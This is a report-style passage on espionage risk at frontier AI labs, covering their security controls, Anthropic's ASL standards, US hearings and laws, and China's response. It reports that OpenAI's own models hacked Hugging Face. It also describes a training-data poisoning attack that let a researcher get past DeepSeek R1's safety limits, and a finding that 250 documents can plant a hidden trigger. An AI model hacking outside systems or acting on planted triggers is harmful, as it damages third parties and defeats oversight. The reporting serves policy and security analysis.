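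OpenAI has published more about its computer systems. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes a company post that lists egress controls (limits on what can leave its network) and insider-risk programmes among its safeguards. OpenAI announced further changes in August 2026, after several of its own AI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was separating riskier work from the internet, logging more activity, reducing "standing privileges" (access that an account keeps permanently) and using AI models to continuously attack its own defences.

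OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its models, but most of them would hinder a human spy too. If an employee has to request access for each task, a hacker who steals that employee's login gets access to less, and the requests leave a record.

### Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. This is weak evidence of counterintelligence work, because the council mainly advises on how governments should use AI. More relevantly, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

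In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for its more dangerous models, in what may be the most detailed list of defences any lab has published. It called the plans non-binding but said many were already in place. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive only temporary access. Researchers would use tools that never gave them the raw file. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices.

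At least part of this plan seems to be in effect, since The Korea Daily reports that several employees must authorise access to Anthropic's core datasets. This rule makes it hard for a spy acting alone to copy the weights. It is less effective if colleagues approve requests out of habit, and it can't stop someone from describing a training method in conversation.

Other measures deal with customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other places where it doesn't offer its services. The ban also covers their foreign subsidiaries. An executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, at the low end of that range. The ban may make distillation harder, but it has little effect on a spy who works at Anthropic.

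Anthropic's attempts to enforce such limits can also backfire. In 2026 users discovered that its coding tool, Claude Code, covertly flagged people who seemed to be in China or connected with Chinese labs, using signs such as their time zone. Gizmodo's *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* describes complaints on Reddit that Anthropic could use the mechanism for worse purposes, and the company's rather sheepish reply.

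Anthropic's October 2026 filing, made before its stock market listing, is probably its most careful public statement on spying. The company said that applicants had used false identities, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that the company described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. It also admitted that its export-control compliance measures had not always worked, and that outsiders had got around its controls. That admission concerns who could use or receive its technology, so it doesn't mean that an intelligence service had a source inside the company.

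### The attackers that Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks has used its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). The third level, ASL-3, required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. The standard covers criminal gangs, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many organisations at once, but not state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

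Since May 14, 2025, Anthropic's security standard has not required protection against most of the insiders relevant to these claims. It previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An engineer who accepts a paid trip to Nanjing and ends up working for the MSS would be state-compromised, however clumsy he was, so Anthropic could meet its standard without being able to stop him.

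Eight days after the change, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post by a critic who accused the company of quietly weakening its protections against insiders. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic recorded the change in its public log, though it called the revision "minor". The timing makes it look as if Anthropic relaxed the standard shortly before having to meet it, but the company may equally have realised that under the old wording it had promised something it couldn't deliver.

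Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, though probably weaker against insiders. It falls well short of SL4, the first level meant to withstand leading state intelligence services. Anthropic may still do a lot to stop the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out, and its bug sweeps would make little sense otherwise, but it doesn't promise to succeed.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the matching protections weren't ready. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

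Anthropic treats security against states mostly as a matter of recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also recommends controls strict enough to stop malicious insiders, including a lab's chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. But it writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

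Anthropic's plans for itself are still ambitious. It intends to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, log all its critical AI development work, and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It is also funding "moonshot" research into stopping the strongest attackers. Some of its commitments depend on its competitors. Where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations, it aims to follow them too. If it had such a powerful model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the danger was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

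The recommendations about theft concern model weights, because Anthropic wrote the policy to prevent catastrophes and a stolen model could help someone cause one. A lab could follow the recommendations fully and still lose its algorithmic secrets, which Dario Amodei said could fit into a few lines of code.

In its list of security goals, Anthropic writes that it "may, at some point in the future" be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. But in the filing, it treated state theft as a present danger. Both can be right if states are already trying but haven't yet made Anthropic a top priority, which is roughly the difference between an SL4 attack and an SL5 one. Blockchain News reports that when Anthropic explained the rewrite, it cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

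### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Korea Daily reports that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and in the documents they open. Facade evidently didn't stop Linwei Ding from copying 14,000 pages between 2022 and 2023, though Google may have improved it since.

In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI were screening job applicants more strictly. Márquez explains in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern* that some companies use Strider, a tool that gathers information about foreign intelligence services' attempts to recruit scientists. If an applicant appears in it, the employer can look further into their family and financial ties. Strider's chief executive has since said that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. That may be true, but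 he has a commercial interest in saying so.

Meta's best-known measure is restricting access to its Superintelligence Lab. According to Constantin, the lab is in a part of the Menlo Park campus that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This should prevent a good deal of gossip, but it wouldn't keep out a spy on the lab's own staff. xAI's clearest public action is its lawsuit against Xuechen Li, the engineer it accused of taking files before he moved to OpenAI.

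The companies' published standards are hard to compare, because only some of them use RAND's levels.

| Company and document | Protection it describes | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Roughly SL3, but weaker on insiders | A commitment to maintain it |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy, most capable models | SL4 | A recommendation to the industry |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | A recommendation; adoption may depend on other labs |
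| OpenAI, 2025 framework | A list of controls, with no RAND level | Required for its more dangerous models |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Protection against hacking and exfiltration, with no RAND level | For the most dangerous models, limited to what is "commercially practicable" |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Enough to stop a motivated attacker that is not a state | The company's own statement |

None of these is an unconditional promise to keep out a determined Chinese intelligence operation. The companies' own documents therefore fit the second claim, that the labs could not stop a determined state, better than any accuser's testimony does.

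### Why the labs don't do more

Security slows research and makes it more expensive. OpenAI's August 2026 changes give some idea of how much, although the company made them to guard against its own models. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed during development at 20%. A lab that spent $10 billion a year on computing for development would therefore spend another $2 billion.

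Restricting information has drawbacks that are harder to measure. A researcher without access to a project may spend a month on a problem that someone on it has already solved, and nobody will notice the duplication. Scientists also like to talk about their work, and some will prefer an employer that lets them.

The trade-off is hardest in hiring. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, note that five of the six technology leaders to whom President Trump had just awarded national medals were immigrants. Stricter vetting would turn away or offend some excellent people, and it might still miss the people it is meant to catch. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer arrested at OpenAI, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held a green card and lived in the United States for more than a decade. American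 law also restricts discrimination by national origin. Yet export rules can require employers to consider nationality, because, as Zhou notes, a company may need government permission to show some technology to people of certain nationalities, even inside the United States.

A lab bears all of these costs but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose four labs know the same secret method, and each independently has a 50% chance of leaking it to China within a year. China then has a 94% chance of getting it. If one lab spends heavily and halves its own risk, the chance falls only to 91%. If all four do so, it falls to 68%. These numbers are invented, and in reality the labs' secrets overlap only partly. Anthropic uses a similar argument to explain why it won't bind itself alone. It says that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

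People who favour light regulation reply that the labs have every reason to protect their own property. Arnold describes this argument but rejects it, comparing the labs to private nuclear facilities and calling for government-audited data centres and federal vetting of staff. A lab that leaks its best method to a competitor may lose customers within months, but the commercial incentive to guard against an intelligence service is weaker. If the MSS kept what it stole to itself, the lab's sales might never suffer, and its managers would have little commercial reason to spend billions on preventing the theft.

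Anthropic concedes that its safety and security goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes the goals partly to make itself work on them despite that conflict.

### Outside checks

A lab could test its security well by hiring attackers with state-level skills, letting them try to steal the weights or a training method, and publishing how far they got. Anthropic said in its 2024 plans that it would bring in outside experts to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. People outside the company would need the results to judge its defences.

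The independent reviews in Anthropic's current policy are less useful for this purpose. Anthropic promises to commission one about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Other reviewers may examine its reports on catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must arrange this if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The policy asks for reviewers who understand dangerous AI capabilities, and they could criticise the company's reasoning about theft but wouldn't necessarily know how to break into a data centre. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had finished building an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, but the goal behind it concerns jailbreaks rather than theft.

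OpenAI and Anthropic also hold ordinary commercial security certifications. An auditor grants one after checking that a company has suitable controls and follows them. This would catch some careless practices, but the auditor doesn't simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through public web addresses, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The files included a draft blog post about an unreleased model. They came from a content management system, which companies use to run their websites, so the lapse is little evidence about the security of the servers that hold the model weights. Still, a foreign intelligence service could have learned Anthropic's plans from the files without recruiting anyone.

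### Whether any lab has confirmed or denied a spy

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have publicly confirmed that it has ever had a Chinese source on its staff. Amodei has come closest. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* summarises his March 2025 remarks as assuming that foreign services had already obtained sensitive information, but he actually said that thieves "may be succeeding", which is a weaker claim.

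The companies' denials lack detail. Google came closest to a flat denial in 2019, when it called Peter Thiel's accusations baseless. OpenAI told a reporter that Gladstone's account of two security flaws appeared outdated, and said that no particular breach had led it to tighten security in 2025. Neither statement addresses whether China has a source at OpenAI. In October 2026, Jacob Coxon said he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* also reports this remark. Neither company seems to have replied in public. A sensible security chief would probably advise against replying, since admitting to one spy would warn any others.

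Anthropic does publicly accuse the Chinese state when its product is involved. In the filing, it said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-supported group had used Claude Code in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Those hackers were misusing a service Anthropic sells, and the company could describe how it caught them.

The filing is also modest evidence that Anthropic knew of no Chinese theft of its model weights. Zhou's summary of the filing mentions attempts to copy Anthropic's models and describes the weights as a target, but reports no theft of them. American courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical after it had already happened, as in a case against Facebook over the misuse of its users' data. If Anthropic had known that China had stolen its weights, its lawyers would therefore have had a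 strong reason to insist on disclosing it. They would have had much less reason to mention a suspected informant who had passed on a few ideas, and they could not have disclosed a theft that nobody had noticed.

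## How the American and Chinese governments have responded

No serving American official appears to have said publicly that Chinese intelligence has a source inside a frontier lab. Officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling the labs' models, and former officials warn that Chinese spies must be targeting the labs too. Federal agencies offer the labs help against espionage, but very few rules require them to accept it.

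### What American officials have said

The administration's most specific accusations are about distillation. They appear in Michael Kratsios's April 2026 memo and the September advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA. These accusations support claim 1, that Chinese actors target the labs, if a company counts as a Chinese actor.

The FBI came closest to saying more in January 2026, when its counterintelligence chief said that Linwei Ding had stolen Google's secrets for China's government. That would be a state-backed breach (claim 3), but the judge's later ruling undercut the FBI's statement.

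Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the American spy agencies, so he should know if any of them has found a Chinese source in a lab. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he also took charge of the White House's AI policy in October 2026. His best-known comments on a lab concern the recorder at OpenAI, though the suspect in that case is Saudi. *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he linked the case to competition in AI.

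In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. None of the report's five published findings is about spies at the labs, though its classified annex could cover them.

| Speaker | Date | What they said | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Mnuchin, treasury secretary | July 2019 | No concerns about Google's work with China's government | None; he was not discussing spies |
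| FBI counterintelligence chief | January 2026 | Ding stole for China's government | 3, but the judge rejected the link to the state |
| Michael Kratsios | April 2026 | Foreign entities, mainly in China, distill American models | 1, if companies count |
| NSA, FBI and CISA | September 2026 | Six Chinese companies did so, probably with Beijing's awareness | 1, if companies count |
| Jay Clayton | October 2026 | The OpenAI recorder case is connected with competition in AI | None about China |
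| House joint report | November 2026 | Chinese progress rests largely on extraction from American models | 1, if companies count |

### The House Intelligence Committee's hearings

The House Intelligence Committee oversees the agencies that would know most about a spy at a lab. It held an open hearing on July 21, 2026, on new threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks, and the labs were one of several topics. The committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) contains the two Republicans' prepared opening statements. AI appears there in lists of new dangers, but neither Republican mentions AI companies.

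DiMolfetta quotes four witnesses, all of whom had left government:

- **Frank Cilluffo**, a former homeland security official, named the labs as a target for the MSS. He wanted to "rethink counterintelligence", because government no longer holds all the keys.
- **H.R. McMaster**, a former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" and needed a lot of work.
- **Ben Buchanan**, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that private companies were now among the main targets. He expected AI to help catch human spies, through kinds of analysis that people can't do. He also asked for stricter enforcement of the limits on chip exports to China.
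- **Seth Jones**, a former Special Operations Command official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said many American states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

In DiMolfetta's account, none of the witnesses described a spy, a theft or a breach at an AI lab. Cilluffo reasoned about what a sensible MSS officer would want, which is a good argument for claim 1. McMaster's complaint is closer to claim 2, that the labs could not stop a determined state, although he criticised the government's defences more than the companies'. The witnesses might know of classified cases that they couldn't describe in an open hearing.

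Cilluffo and Jones returned for a later hearing with David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who had worked in both Trump administrations. Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked in his opening statement, which the committee published, whether "the counterintelligence equivalent of 9/11 waits, undetected". He accused China and Russia of "cultivating insiders" in the United States, but did not say where.

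*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, by Feith, begins with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which China uses a model stolen from a "compromised American AI lab" to break into American military networks. Feith told the committee that "pieces" of each part of this scenario had already happened. For the part about the labs, he cited Ding's case, the distillation campaigns and the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. He gave no example of China stealing a frontier model, though a reader could easily come away thinking it had already done so.

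### The House China committee's hearings

On April 16, the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on AI theft. The committee's *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026) lists three witnesses: Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded CrowdStrike, and Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution.

Mahmood, who repeated Gladstone's claims about stolen weights, also testified about sabotage. He said that in 2025 a Western researcher planted text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would collect it as training data. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and the researcher could then get past the model's safety limits. Mahmood argued that Chinese intelligence could do far worse to American models, and cited research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a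 model. The danger is real, but the researcher never had to get into DeepSeek, so this kind of sabotage doesn't require penetrating a lab.

He thinks states are regularly stealing the weights, but his request to Congress was modest. He asked for well-staffed government offices with real influence over AI policy, and said the national security agencies should help companies that request it.

The committee returned to espionage on June 25. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Chinese services treat American companies, professors and researchers as "fair targets", according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026). When lawmakers turned to AI labs, they cited Alibaba's alleged distillation of Anthropic's models as their example.

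The sharpest exchange came when Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, questioned a witness about old social media posts calling for Chinese Americans to lose their citizenship, as Legis1 reports. Some speakers warned against broad anti-China measures, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). One of the three witnesses was John Yang, a civil rights lawyer.

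Mahmood and Feith both cited Ding's case, and Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'* reports that a former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a Google engineer who had stolen AI secrets "for China". These references to the same case amount to one piece of evidence.

### Laws and orders on lab security

The American government has mainly offered the labs information and advice. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. According to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, the memorandum directed agencies to make sure the AI industry could get relevant counterintelligence information.

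The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI centre work with leading AI developers to protect against hackers and insider threats. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Its recommendations are for federal agencies and do not bind the labs.

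The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023. A section of the defence act for 2026 now requires the agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), requires the agency to identify weaknesses in advanced AI, ways to defend it, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a rival most if it got access to them. This analysis could help a lab decide whether to spend more on guarding its weights or its methods.

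The section has been law since December 18, 2025, but it binds only the NSA. Companies may work with the agency "on a voluntary basis", and nothing requires them to follow the guidance. The section sets no deadline and lets the NSA issue the guidance in classified form, so outsiders might never see it.

Another part of the same act requires the defence secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon uses, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). The standards could bind a lab that sells to the Pentagon if the department puts them into its contracts.

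In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, or until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may offer threat intelligence, simulated attacks, joint security research, better protection for data centres and help with vetting staff.

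The help with vetting could be the most valuable part, because a lab can check an applicant's degrees and references, but only the government can check whether their name appears in an intercepted message from an MSS officer. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce which companies have joined or to publicly report what they find.

Earlier that month Trump had also signed an executive order on AI security. Its aims include protecting American intellectual property from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its best-known measure is a 30-day government review of powerful models before release. The review tests what a model can do, so it is unlikely to reveal a spy among the people who built it. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move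 faster on AI* (2026) describes the review as voluntary.

Congress could go a little further. By July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) had approved a bill that would expand the role of the AI Security Center and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats. The bill would also deny intelligence funding to "National Labs" (government research centres such as Los Alamos, not AI companies) that admit people from China, Russia or Iran. The Senate Intelligence Committee's version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reached the Senate calendar in May.

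The clearest legal duty on the labs themselves comes from a state law, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety practices of their own choosing, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. They must also report some serious incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a lab would not have to report that a spy had copied its weights if nobody was hurt.

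| Measure | Status | Whom it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Published policy | Nobody outside government |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6601 | Law | The NSA, to write guidance |
| Defence act for 2026, security framework | Law | The Pentagon; perhaps its suppliers, through contracts |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Large developers, to publish and follow their own practices |
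| Executive order, June 2026 | Issued | Agencies; model review is voluntary for companies |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Issued | Agencies, to offer partnerships |
| House and Senate intelligence bills for 2027 | Approved by committees | Nobody unless enacted |

None of these requires a lab to reach a particular security level, have its staff vetted or tell the FBI about a suspected spy. DiMolfetta also notes that the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum computing, where executive orders direct the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American research from foreign spies.

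### Why labs can't vet like spy agencies

People who want stricter vetting sometimes suggest giving lab employees security clearances. A company can get them only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it, and only for employees who need access to classified information. A lab with a Pentagon contract can get clearances for the people working on that contract. But a new training method belongs to the lab and usually isn't classified, so knowing it doesn't qualify a researcher for a clearance.

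Clearances also normally go only to American citizens, so a lab that required one for all its important work would have to exclude most of its foreign researchers. And clearances don't stop every spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years while holding one.

Employment law limits what a lab can do by itself. The Civil Rights Act bars most employers from discriminating by national origin, and a separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and most green-card holders from discrimination based on citizenship. Both have exceptions for jobs in which the government imposes a security or citizenship requirement, but a lab can't create an exception by deciding that its work is sensitive.

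A company trying to comply with export controls can be accused of hiring discrimination. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum. The company had said that export controls limited it to hiring citizens and green-card holders. The department dropped the case in 2025, but a cautious employer would still notice that the government had sued over a policy meant to protect American technology.

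A lab may still ask every employee about second jobs, foreign payments and unusual downloads. It generally can't give applicants a lie detector test, as the CIA does, because a 1988 law forbids most private employers from using them. The tests may not help much anyway, since the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two while spying for Moscow.

The need to protect intelligence sources also limits how much the government can help labs vet their staff. Suppose the FBI learns from a source inside the MSS that someone on a particular research team is passing on secrets. If it warns the lab and the lab suddenly dismisses the person, the MSS may identify the source. The FBI may therefore say nothing, or tell one cleared executive who can't explain the matter to anyone else. The executive then has to act on an accusation that neither the lab nor the employee can check. If the tip is wrong, an innocent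 researcher may lose their career without learning why.

### How much control the government should take

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the political scientist Arnold want the government to take much more control of lab security. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected a government project in which a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and thought that nothing less would protect the most powerful systems from China. Arnold proposes audits and federal vetting, which would be less drastic. Both have a strong point about capability, because no private company has the NSA's intelligence or the FBI's powers to investigate. A government could also impose the same security costs on every lab at once, so that no company fell behind its rivals by spending more.

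Others think a government project would make things worse. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and provoke it to respond, perhaps with sabotage. The Gladstone report also put Nathan Labenz off a government project. Crawford, who wants much stronger counterintelligence, warned in July that the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states.

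The US government's own security failures, including the theft of its security-clearance files and Edward Snowden's leaks, weaken the case for putting it in charge of AI labs. A government-run lab would have better intelligence about its enemies, but it could still hire a systems administrator who leaks its secrets.

Feith takes a middle position, proposing a "security compact" in which the government provides classified intelligence, vetting and help with investigations, while the labs meet serious standards for access, monitoring and suppliers. He would begin with voluntary help for start-ups and add obligations if they receive classified information or sensitive contracts, because he doesn't want to turn them all into defence contractors. He doesn't say what would happen to a frontier lab that signed the compact and then missed the standards, which is where a voluntary scheme is weakest.

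The case for government control is much stronger for weights than for methods, because the rules would cover fewer people. Federal vetting for the few who need the raw weights would disrupt little research, and a lab could probably find enough citizens to do the work. Vetting everyone who knows an important method would be slow and would exclude many foreign researchers.

Supporters of stricter rules can make their case without proving that China is already inside a lab. If China is trying to get in and the labs couldn't stop a determined state, better protection is worth paying for even if every attempt so far has failed. A politician's support for such rules is therefore poor evidence that he has seen proof of a spy.

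### Beijing's denials and warnings

China officially denies stealing companies' secrets. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies for commercial advantage. American officials have since repeatedly accused China of breaking that promise. Martin notes that Beijing routinely denies hacking operations, although governments and private researchers have attributed many to it. China's replies about AI in 2026 dealt mainly with distillation rather than spying.

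In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, listed six major risks from AI in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator. He put the threat to the country's political and ideological security first, arguing that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk.

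Chen mentioned espionage and data leaks among his concerns, and criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". He did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China, and he did not mention China's own use of AI in hacking.

The article is decent evidence of motive. If Chen believes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models endanger the country's infrastructure, his officers have a defensive reason to find out what those companies will build next, as well as the commercial one that American officials usually stress. The article doesn't show whether they have succeeded. The MSS could have published the same warning with or without a good source at Anthropic, since Anthropic had announced Mythos's abilities itself.

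Beijing also seems to worry about leaks from its own AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. That fear is reasonable. When Trump offered American labs protection in the memorandum NSPM-11, he also ordered the director of national intelligence to make "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" a priority. If that work uncovered an American lab's unpublished method in a Chinese company's files, Washington could have better evidence of a leak than any of the hearings produced.
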